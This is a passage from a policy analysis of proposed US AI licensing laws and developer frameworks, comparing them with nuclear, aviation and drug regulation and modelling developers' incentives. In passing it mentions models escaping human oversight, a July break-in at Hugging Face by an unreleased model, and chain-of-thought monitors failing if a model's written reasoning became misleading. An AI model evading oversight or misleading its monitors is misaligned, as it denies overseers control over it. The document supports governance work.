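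The GPT-5.6 episode shows that some outsiders can use a model while it awaits approval. Under a licensing law, whether they could would depend on how the law defines release. If a preview for 50 companies is not a release, a developer could put a model into fairly wide use before anyone had approved it. But if giving any outsider access is a release, the developer might need permission to let red-teamers attack its safeguards, and would then have trouble gathering the evidence for its application.

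The approval that Hashim and colleagues describe applies to release. They do not describe a restriction on training or staff use while an application is pending, or a deadline for the decision. A rule that applied only to release would let a developer keep improving the model and use it to build a successor. The released model might also differ from the one the reviewers examined, so the law would need to specify how much change requires a new application.

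An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, states that the programme's purpose is to give Congress "empirical data" for deciding how to oversee AI. The programme was meant more to inform future regulation than to judge whether a developer had made its safety case.

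### FRONTIER and the power to block

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary written at the time, explains that they took the bill's core from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier.

The official title of the *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, refers to oversight of both "development and deployment". The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later substantial modifications. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated training" of such a model, so the bill could apply to a company before it has a finished model to test.

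Developers did not have to stop training a model just because it was covered during training. Under the July version, licensed verification organisations would assess whether each very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed. Each large developer would also need an outside auditor to certify that it was following its framework. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains approvingly that the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

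This design could fix a weakness in California's SB 53, which lets a developer promise almost anything in its framework. A verifier could reject a clause that promised only "appropriate measures" while safeguards were incomplete. But the verifier would judge the framework, which can be adequate even when the safety case for a new model is inadequate. Unless the framework required a pause, the developer could continue until the Commerce Department found an imminent risk.

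It would be hard to show early in the interim period that a catastrophe was imminent. A government lawyer would have struggled to do so in August 2026, while Astra was unreleased and partly isolated. An emergency power becomes easier to use as the evidence of danger improves, so it works best after a model has begun to do harm.

Trahan's revised version still relies on verification organisations and lets the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

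Senate negotiators also worked on a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that their draft would combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Depending on its wording, it could apply throughout training and internal use, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's decision. But courts usually enforce such duties after someone has been hurt.

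### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government much earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

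Testing before internal deployment would be a large change. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate in September for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The coalition had in mind recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight. With evaluators already inside the company, testing could start as soon as a model was ready. The government would also learn about models that the developer never planned to sell.

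The draft also covers training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to "specify" limits on how fast their models improve, or on the resources they put into new ones, and then keep to those limits. CAISI could also set a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The limits on development would apply whether or not a model had crossed a capability threshold, as would the 60- to 90-day wait that Dario Amodei has proposed for internal use.

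Limits on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to check than limits on capability growth. Even with internal data, Anthropic and METR struggled to tell whether Anthropic's progress had doubled. The word "specify" suggests that companies would propose their own limits. If so, the effect of the limits would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject any that were too generous to slow development.

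Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If this liability covered unreleased models, Hugging Face could have sought compensation for the July break-in without showing that OpenAI had broken a testing rule. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful at every stage, including stages that no regulator monitors. It is less useful against the worst outcomes, since a company could not pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

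Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main duties would not begin until mid-2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that authority as "targeted" and meant for a serious and immediate danger. For the first 18 months, the strictest of the drafts would therefore work much like a law that only lets the government block models. State laws would still apply during that time because the bill sets a minimum that states may exceed.

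### OpenAI's blueprint and deemed approval

OpenAI proposed deemed approval on 2 June 2026 in a blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) reprints the blueprint under the same title, with a critical commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the models' capabilities, the effectiveness of their safeguards and the remaining risk. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could deploy the model "without penalty".

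Even if CAISI finished on time, the developer would not need its approval to release a model. The deadline would only limit how long the developer had to wait. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would make the final decision. It could release a model against CAISI's advice, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

Merger law in the United States uses a similar waiting period. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the authorities and wait 30 days, after which they may complete the deal if nobody has acted. But the authorities can extend the wait by requesting more information, and they can still sue after it ends, whereas OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI neither power.

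The case for a deadline is reasonable. Without one, an agency could keep a model off the market for months by not finishing its review, whether from lack of money or for political reasons, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. Meanwhile, hospitals and security teams would go without a model that might be safe. Khan accepts that avoiding "a single government censor" is a legitimate aim.

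Khan's main criticism is that such a gate binds developers only as far as the evaluator can keep up, so the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. The Great American AI Act draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for the agency. Khan expects the cost of running tests to be manageable at that level, but doubts that CAISI could attract scarce experts, whom industry pays much more, or quickly set up classified computing systems. To make the evaluation meaningful, Congress could match the agency's funding to its workload or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension.

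An example shows how much the default matters. Suppose developers submit ten models on the same day to an evaluator with three teams, and each team takes 30 days to evaluate a model. The evaluator finishes three models by day 30, six by day 60, nine by day 90 and the last by day 120.

| Rule | Models examined before release | Models released unexamined | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, no deadline | 10 | 0 | 120 days |
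| Deemed approval after 60 days | 6 | 4 | 60 days |
| The same, with one 30-day extension | 9 | 1 | 90 days |
| Power to block, no waiting period | 0 | 10 | None |

With six teams instead of three, the evaluator would finish all ten within 60 days, and no model would receive deemed approval without being examined. The same legal text can be nearly as thorough as an approval rule or have large gaps, depending on the evaluator's budget. Any models left unexamined would not necessarily be the safest ones unless the evaluator could choose its own order and knew roughly which models were most dangerous.

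Khan also questions whether anyone could run the system soon. CAISI would have to invent methods for measuring recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up AI development) and loss of control, and few outside auditors have the right skills. Demand for auditors is already rising because the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Khan suggests that the government could assess the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since the country has only about five frontier developers.

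OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods were ready, developers would temporarily face neither a working federal system nor the overridden state laws. The three federal proposals of late 2026 avoid this gap by leaving stronger state laws in place.

The blueprint requires companies to secure the weights of unreleased models and proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover highly capable internal deployments, but it requires no evaluation before staff use a model. Its duty to report dangerous behaviour refers to "deployed models", so it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI had shifted its position by August, when it asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation.

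### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic published its own proposals eight days after OpenAI. Khan describes them and an accompanying essay by Amodei as proposing testing modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government can block or reverse a deployment that fails. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) is more tentative. It says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments and lists options for policymakers to combine.

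The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. An agency could then act on four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
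2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The first violation comes closest to covering an unfinished safety case, because the agency could act on a missing document without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The third would discourage a developer from giving its evaluator three days with a model and then releasing it. But the usual remedies are fines and a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. The government could restrict a model already in use, but only in extreme cases. A developer that released a model too early might therefore keep selling it while being barred from releasing the next one.

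Anthropic's framework would also require a system card only when a model is released for "general access". A restricted release such as Mythos Preview's would not require one, although the model would appear in the next risk report, up to six months later. Those reports would also have to cover models used only inside the company if they were substantially riskier than the ones it sells. The framework does not require a developer to wait for an evaluator before continuing training or letting staff use a model.

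To prevent abuse of these powers, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court to impose a remedy and might be barred from relying on its own view of the risk. If a catastrophe were imminent, a provisional order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Delay would also favour the developer here, but only after the government had stopped the model. For severe risks, this seems better than deemed approval because the model stays off the market while the court considers the evidence.

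In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

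An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but its power to block deployments appears considerably narrower. The framework would let an agency ban further deployments because an evaluation was missing or rushed. Under the bill, as Politico describes it, only an imminent risk would justify blocking a deployment. The bill's list of dangers also leaves out automated AI research, which the framework includes and which matters most before release. The 72 hours start when the evaluator finishes, so they don't limit how long a developer might use a model before then.

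Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. This is plausible because the bill would override some state laws and could narrow powers the government has already used, such as the export controls of June 2026.

### What could continue while a decision is pending

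| Draft | What brings the rule into play | What it could stop | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Training, then use or release | Release, and use beyond training and evaluation, if the risk is unreasonable | The developer, with outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release | Release without approval | Independent verification organisations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | That model | Independent verification organisations |
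| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal or external deployment | Release of a dangerous model; growth beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned public release | Nothing beyond the wait for an evaluation | CAISI |
| Anthropic's framework | One of four violations | Further deployments; in extreme cases, use of a released model | An independent evaluator |
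| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of a listed harm | Release or use | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |

Most of these rules would have made little difference to Astra in August 2026. OpenAI was not yet releasing the model, so a rule about release would have left it free to continue training and internal work on whatever terms it chose. The rules would have mattered at the launch on 3 September, which an approval rule could have postponed indefinitely. Under deemed approval with a 60-day deadline, if OpenAI had submitted Astra on 7 August, it would have been free to release the model by 6 October at the latest, whether or not CAISI had finished.

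Even a long postponement would not have affected OpenAI's decision on 28 August to restart its largest reinforcement learning run, because that run was for a later model. SB 1047 would have required security measures and a means of shutting the run down, but would have allowed the training itself. Of these drafts, the SAFE AI Act most clearly gives an outsider a say in such a restart, but only if CAISI had already set a limit that the new run would exceed. Its evaluators, working in the building, would probably have known about the run. The final text should specify whether they could delay such a run while they study a model like Astra, because testing before deployment comes too late to prevent harm during training.

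## How nuclear power, aviation and medicine permit operation for a limited time

Regulators in other industries have long had to decide what may continue while a safety argument is incomplete or has just weakened. In the United States, a nuclear plant may run for several days with a broken emergency generator. Airlines may fly an aircraft with a known design fault if they follow temporary instructions, and drug companies may sell some medicines before showing that patients benefit. Only the nuclear rule sets both a deadline and what the operator must do if it misses that deadline.

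### Nuclear plants: hours set in advance

Every US reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, a binding list of limits and equipment requirements. Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* that some of the limits, called safety limits, protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. An operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down and cannot restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally authorises it.

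US federal regulations define limiting conditions for operation as the lowest performance levels of equipment that a nuclear plant needs to operate safely. If a plant falls below one, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedial action that the plant's technical specifications permit. A newer set of reactor rules gives operators the same choice.

The remedial action usually has a time limit. Reactors have backup equipment so that no single failure can disable a safety function. According to an NRC letter, the specifications preserve this protection by requiring all the backups to work. While one is broken, a second failure could be serious. The NRC accepts that extra risk for the short time allowed.

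For example, emergency diesel generators power a plant's safety equipment if the electricity grid fails. Suppose one of a plant's two generators fails at noon on a Monday. The deadlines below for checking and repairing it come from one plant's specifications, which the NRC publishes. The shutdown steps are typical steps from another NRC document, which lists them for a failed containment seal.

| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
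|---|---|
| Tuesday noon (24 hours) | Established that the other generator does not share the fault, or tested it |
| Following Monday noon (7 days) | Repaired the failed generator |
| If not repaired, 6 pm that Monday | Stopped the nuclear reaction (hot standby) |
| If not repaired, midnight on Tuesday | Cooled the reactor below boiling point (cold shutdown) |

The check on the first day matters because a shared cause, such as bad fuel, could disable both generators. If both have failed, the operator has two hours to restore them before it must begin shutting down. The NRC says it allows this time because an immediate shutdown could destabilise the grid and cut off the plant's remaining power supply. The two-hour limit balances that risk against the risk of continuing to operate.

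A separate 14-day limit covers the total time the plant can fail to meet the condition. Without it, another part of the power system could break just before the generator returned to service, starting a new allowance, and the plant could run for weeks without ever having all its backups. Even this protection was open to negotiation, since the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, proposed changes to these overall limits for several reactor designs in 2005 (TSTF, 2005).

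Operators can also get more time for particular jobs. A temporary note in the same plant's specifications extends the seven-day limit to 14 days if the generator is unavailable solely because staff are cleaning and recoating its fuel storage tank. The extension applies only while the fuel in the generator's smaller day tank stays above the low-level alarm point.

The design has two strengths. The NRC and the operator agree on the time limit before anything breaks, when nobody yet needs an extension, and when the time runs out, the NRC does not have to prove that the plant is dangerous. Under deemed approval, by contrast, a missed deadline lets the developer proceed. A default rule also requires shutdown when the specifications offer no other action. For one common reactor design, a draft TSTF proposal sets the limit for reaching cold shutdown under this rule at 37 hours.

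### Aviation: the 737 MAX between its crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic flight control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued an emergency directive.

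In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the FAA said that an unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines had three days to add instructions to their flight manuals on how to recover if the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft. It called the directive "interim action" but set no end date, saying only that it "might consider further rulemaking" if someone later identified a final action.

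The FAA had already decided that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS, as its administrator later told Congress. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. It harshly criticizes Boeing and the FAA but relies heavily on their own documents. It reports that the FAA removed the name MCAS from the draft directive because the agency thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was inadequate because it didn't explain MCAS or require any training on it.

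On 3 December the FAA estimated how many more crashes would occur if Boeing never fixed the system. According to The Columbian, the estimate was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, which the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The agency's guidelines call for at least a directive when the figure exceeds 0.02, and it had already issued one.

The number of crashes expected over a fleet's lifetime is a poor guide to the risk during a wait of several months. If 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, there would be about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, 400 aircraft flying from December to July would have had roughly a 3% chance of a crash. This may help explain why waiting for a fix seemed tolerable, although the FAA has not published such a calculation.

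The estimate also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If one in ten did, the same rough calculation would put the chance at about one in four. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

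Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told the newspaper how such figures can arise. For an earlier analysis of a different problem, he asked several FAA pilots how often crews would fail to respond properly. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended independent review of these assessments and suggested the nuclear regulator's methods as a model. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

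Boeing and the FAA expected the interim to be short. On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA expected it by July 2019. By March 2019, Boeing was working towards 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). No one had committed to stop flying if Boeing missed any of these dates. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the fleet to 387 and exposed more passengers to the fault each month.

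An FAA spokesperson quoted in The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019) said it was clear "from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed", but the agency thought the new instructions would control the danger. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". The FAA had also counted on pilots when it certified MCAS, so the interim measure relied on the part of the original safety argument that the first crash had called into doubt.

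On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the aircraft, but senior officials wanted to examine the data first. The NZ Herald reports that one engineer's preliminary estimate was a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency then worked with Boeing, other regulators and independent panels to identify seven safety issues.

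The aircraft returned to service only after the FAA recertified it on 18 November 2020, according to HSToday. The replacement directive required new flight control and display software, new crew procedures, wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight, far more than the quick software fix Boeing had predicted. The 2018 directive might have had a different result if it had automatically grounded the fleet on a set date, for example in mid-January, unless the fix was ready. That would have been costly for airlines, but missing Boeing's six-week estimate would then have been a reason to stop and reconsider.

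### Medicine: drugs with a trial still to come

Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases when they offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company can rely on an indirect measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit such as longer life. The company must usually then run a confirmatory trial on a timetable agreed with the FDA. If the trial fails to show the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

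These trials often run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general, covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late.

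The other 69 incomplete approvals had no overdue trial, so the count of 35 is not evidence that most companies ignore their timetables. But it leaves out trials that companies finished late, so missed dates were more common than it suggests. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, two public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

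Some delays have ordinary causes. Medical Economics mentions changes in the standard treatment, which can make a trial's design outdated, and sales of a drug from one company to another. Approval can also slow a trial, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them something else. Meanwhile, the company is already selling the drug, and researchers quoted by HCPLive concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

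The FDA could withdraw a drug because evidence was missing, but patients who might be benefiting would then lose it without any evidence that it had failed. By the 2022 review, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all accelerated approvals. Half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, which suggests that the threat of withdrawal was fairly remote for most of the programme's history.

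In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval, and required companies to report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Previously, the FDA could only recommend that the trial start early.

There is some evidence that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that cancer drugs moved to full approval nearly two years sooner when the trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval. Part of that difference may be due to funding, since well-funded companies are more likely both to start early and to finish quickly. But the reform makes sense, because the FDA has the most influence over a company that is still waiting for permission to sell.

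The change does not ensure that the first decision is sound. In a later review of 24 drugs, the HHS OIG found problems with three approvals, which the FDA had granted despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of those three drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late.

### What AI rules could borrow

An AI rule could copy the nuclear deadline by specifying the state a model must return to if its developer has not completed the safety case in time. That state might be one in which staff could only test the model on an isolated network and customers could not use it.

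A cap on the whole interim period, like the 14-day limit, would also be useful. Anthropic's 2025 clause lacked such a cap, which would prevent a series of reasonable short extensions from becoming permanent.

When one AI safeguard fails, the developer should likewise promptly check whether the others share the fault. For example, several monitors may all depend on reading a model's chain of thought, and they could all fail if its written reasoning became misleading.

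The clearest lesson from the 737 MAX is to limit growth while the fault remains. A regulator willing to let existing aircraft fly could still have stopped new deliveries. An AI developer could freeze the number of users, or the number of copies of a model working as agents, until its safety case is ready. Such a limit matters more for AI because a developer can add a million users far faster than Boeing can build 150 aircraft.

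The other lesson is to test the people who serve as the backup. Staff who respond to alerts have a role like that of the MAX pilots. In OpenAI's September incident, staff acknowledged the alert promptly, but that did not stop the run. A safety case that relies on such staff should use measured response times, not an assumption like the FAA's one in 100.

As in the drug reform, AI developers could be required to start gathering the evidence that takes longest before release. This could mean that outside evaluators already have access to the model, an agreed plan and a date for their report, which would be a much stronger commitment than a promise to hire them after launch.

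### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear and aviation regulators have decades of records on how often equipment fails. AI developers have no comparable accident statistics for new models, and the worst outcomes may never have happened, so nobody could calculate that a model is safe to use for 30 days but not for 60. The FAA's estimate shows that sensor data is not enough if the result also depends on a guess about people. A time limit for AI would have to be a judgement about how long society should tolerate missing evidence. Such a limit is still worth having, as long as nobody presents it as a measurement of risk.

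AI also lacks an agreed safe state. An aircraft on the ground cannot crash, and a reactor in cold shutdown is much safer than one at full power, although it still needs cooling. A model that is not running cannot attack anyone, but someone can still steal it, and a sudden withdrawal can leave defenders without a tool they rely on, as the export controls of June 2026 did. A rule would need to define a safe state for each kind of use and perhaps allow a short, fixed time to reach it, as the NRC does when both generators fail.

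The most awkward difference is that an AI model can change during the review, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same throughout its confirmatory trial and a generator stays as its specifications describe it. AI developers routinely make changes as large as the one Boeing made to MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing completed an analysis of MCAS failures, then gave the system more power during flight testing and did not redo the analysis.

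A temporary permission for AI would therefore have to cover one checkpoint with a stated set of tools, and end when the developer changes the checkpoint or the tools. The change should not start a new permission period, because a developer could then gain another few weeks by updating the model.

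## What each rule gives developers a reason to do

A developer that loses money every day its model stays off the market has a reason to finish the safety case quickly. It also has a reason to put off admitting that it needs one. Company policies, laws and drafts mostly use one of four rules for release, and they affect these two motives differently:

- Under a stop rule, the developer cannot release the model until its safety case is complete.
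- Under a substitution rule, it can release the model once other safeguards give the same assurance as the required ones, as in Anthropic's 2025 clause.
- Under provisional release, it can sell the model with provisional safeguards but must finish the case by a deadline or withdraw the model.
- Under deemed approval, it can release the model if a reviewer misses a deadline.

### What a stop rule rewards

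In this hypothetical example, an AI model is ready to sell on the day it crosses a capability threshold, and its developer needs 60 days to complete the safety case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Gain from each day the model is on sale | $5 million |
| s | Days saved by preparing the case early | 30 |
| c | Cost of that preparation | $40 million |
| d | Days by which the developer declares the crossing late | 20 |
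| q | Chance that someone finds out | 0.1 |
| F | Penalty if someone does | To be worked out |

Early preparation pays when v × s is greater than c. Here it costs $40 million and brings 30 more days of sales, worth $150 million. It would still pay if the developer saw only a 30% chance of ever crossing this threshold.

A developer profits from declaring late that it has crossed a threshold when the sales it makes during the delay are worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If twenty days of sales are worth $100 million and the developer has a one in ten chance of paying the penalty, only a penalty above $1 billion would deter it.

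The developer makes that gain only if it quietly works on the case while selling the model during the 20 days. If it sold the model for 20 days without working on the case and then stopped for the full 60, it would have as many days of sales as an honest developer, only earlier. Early work on the case doesn't prove concealment, though, because an honest developer that prepared well would have the same records, so the date of the first worrying test result is better evidence.

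Preparation also gives developers less reason to hide a crossing. A developer with only 10 days of work left on its safety case can gain at most 10 days by hiding the crossing, so a $500 million penalty would be enough to deter it. A developer that has already completed its case gains nothing by hiding the crossing.

### The fines on the books

Most of the largest fines in current law are far below $1 billion. The table shows how likely discovery would have to be for each fine to deter the 20-day delay.

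| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, after a first violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, company with $10 billion in turnover | $300 million | More than 33% |
| EU AI Act, company with $40 billion in turnover | $1.2 billion | More than 8% |

Even if a California court counted each of the 20 days as a separate violation, the fine would be $20 million against a gain of $100 million. Better monitoring could therefore make Europe's fines deter developers, but California's fine would still be too small.

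A penalty measured in days would avoid part of this problem, because a fixed fine becomes weaker as the business grows. In the example, $1 billion equals 200 days of sales, so a rule that kept the model off the market for more than 200 days after discovery would deter the delay whatever a day of sales was worth. But a newer model may replace the old one well before then, in which case the ban would have to cover the developer's next models too, as in Anthropic's framework for legislation.

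### How long a provisional release should last

Suppose the developer may sell the model for a fixed period while it finishes the safety case, and must then withdraw it until the case is complete. Preparation still cuts the work from 60 days to 30.

| Provisional period | Days off the market without preparation | Days off the market with preparation | Gain from preparing, before its cost | Gain from declaring 20 days late, without and with preparation |
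|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stop rule) | 60 | 30 | $150 million | $100 million; $100 million |
| 30 days | 30 | 0 | $150 million | $100 million; none |
| 45 days | 15 | 0 | $75 million | $75 million; none |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | None | None; none |

With a 90-day period, the developer can sell the model from the first day whether it takes 30 days or 60 to complete the safety case, so spending $40 million on preparation would not let it start selling any earlier. Preparation stops being profitable once the period reaches 52 days.

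A 30-day period works much better because it preserves the full reward for preparing and removes a prepared developer's reason to hide the crossing. The period should therefore match the time a well-prepared developer needs. Setting it would be difficult because regulators would depend on developers for much of their information, and developers benefit from a longer period. The EU's limit of 15 business days for a late Model Report is short enough to preserve the reward in this example, but it applies only to the report.

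During the 30-day period, the public relies on safeguards that may not work, and the developer's accounts don't reflect that risk. A stop rule avoids the risk if developers obey it. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, that may justify a stop rule, even though it gives developers a stronger temptation to hide the crossing and requires heavy spending on detection.

The deadline also has to be believable. If the developer expects an extension whenever it asks, it will act as if the period were 90 days. Drug companies with overdue trials had good reason to expect leniency.

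### Substitutes and slow reviewers

Under a substitution rule, a developer profits from having the substitutes ready early. If they take ten days to build, having them ready when the model crosses the threshold is worth $50 million. Once the model is on sale, finishing the full safeguards brings in money only if the substitutes were driving customers away. In the example, spending $40 million to finish 30 days sooner would be worthwhile only if the substitutes were costing the developer more than about 27% of its daily gain.

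Crude safeguards, such as a filter that blocks all questions about biology, can therefore be useful because annoyed customers give the developer a commercial reason to build better ones. Anthropic's 2025 clause weakened this incentive by favouring whichever adequate substitute customers would notice least.

Under deemed approval, the developer benefits when the reviewer is slow. The developer could delay the review by answering questions late or handing over records in a form that takes weeks to read. A reviewer could prevent this by pausing the review deadline until it has full answers.

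Deemed approval also makes a strong safety case less valuable. Suppose a reviewer that can refuse a model would send back a weak case, and the 30-day delay would cost the developer $150 million. Strengthening the case beforehand would cost $100 million. If the reviewer examines every case, the developer saves money by strengthening its own. But if four models in ten go through unexamined, as in the earlier example of an evaluator with three teams, a weak case costs only $90 million on average, so the developer saves money by submitting it as it is. OpenAI's blueprint would not let the reviewer refuse a model, so the only penalty for a weak case would be any embarrassment when the findings were published.

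| Rule | Prepare early? | Declare late? | Finish slowly? | Argue weakly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | Yes | Yes, unless the penalty is very large | No | Yes, if the reviewer is lenient |
| Substitution | Yes for the substitutes, rarely for the full case | Yes, if the substitutes aren't ready | Yes, if there is no end date | Yes, about whether the substitutes are equal |
| Provisional release | Yes, if the period is short | Only if the case will miss the deadline | Yes, until the deadline | Yes, if nobody checks the finished case |
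| Deemed approval | Only if the clock starts with a complete case | Yes, to avoid the wait | Yes, if the clock keeps running | Yes, if the reviewer is overloaded |

A stop rule puts the most pressure on the quality of review, because each day the developer spends improving its safety case costs it $5 million. The developer will want to submit the weakest case that will pass. If its own executives decide what passes, the standard could fall quite far even if nobody lies.

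### When a rival releases first

A competitor's release can raise or lower v. If customers start switching and are hard to win back, each lost day costs more. If v is $10 million a day, early preparation is worth $300 million, but deterring a late declaration takes a penalty of $2 billion. If the competitor has already taken most of the market, v might fall to $1 million a day. Preparation would then bring in $30 million, less than it costs.

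Companies usually say the pressure is rising. Constantin reports that Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial". OpenAI has complained that its September pause hurt it competitively. Neither statement gives a dollar cost per day of delay, so the $5 million in the example remains a guess.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements, on several conditions, after a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the rival. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

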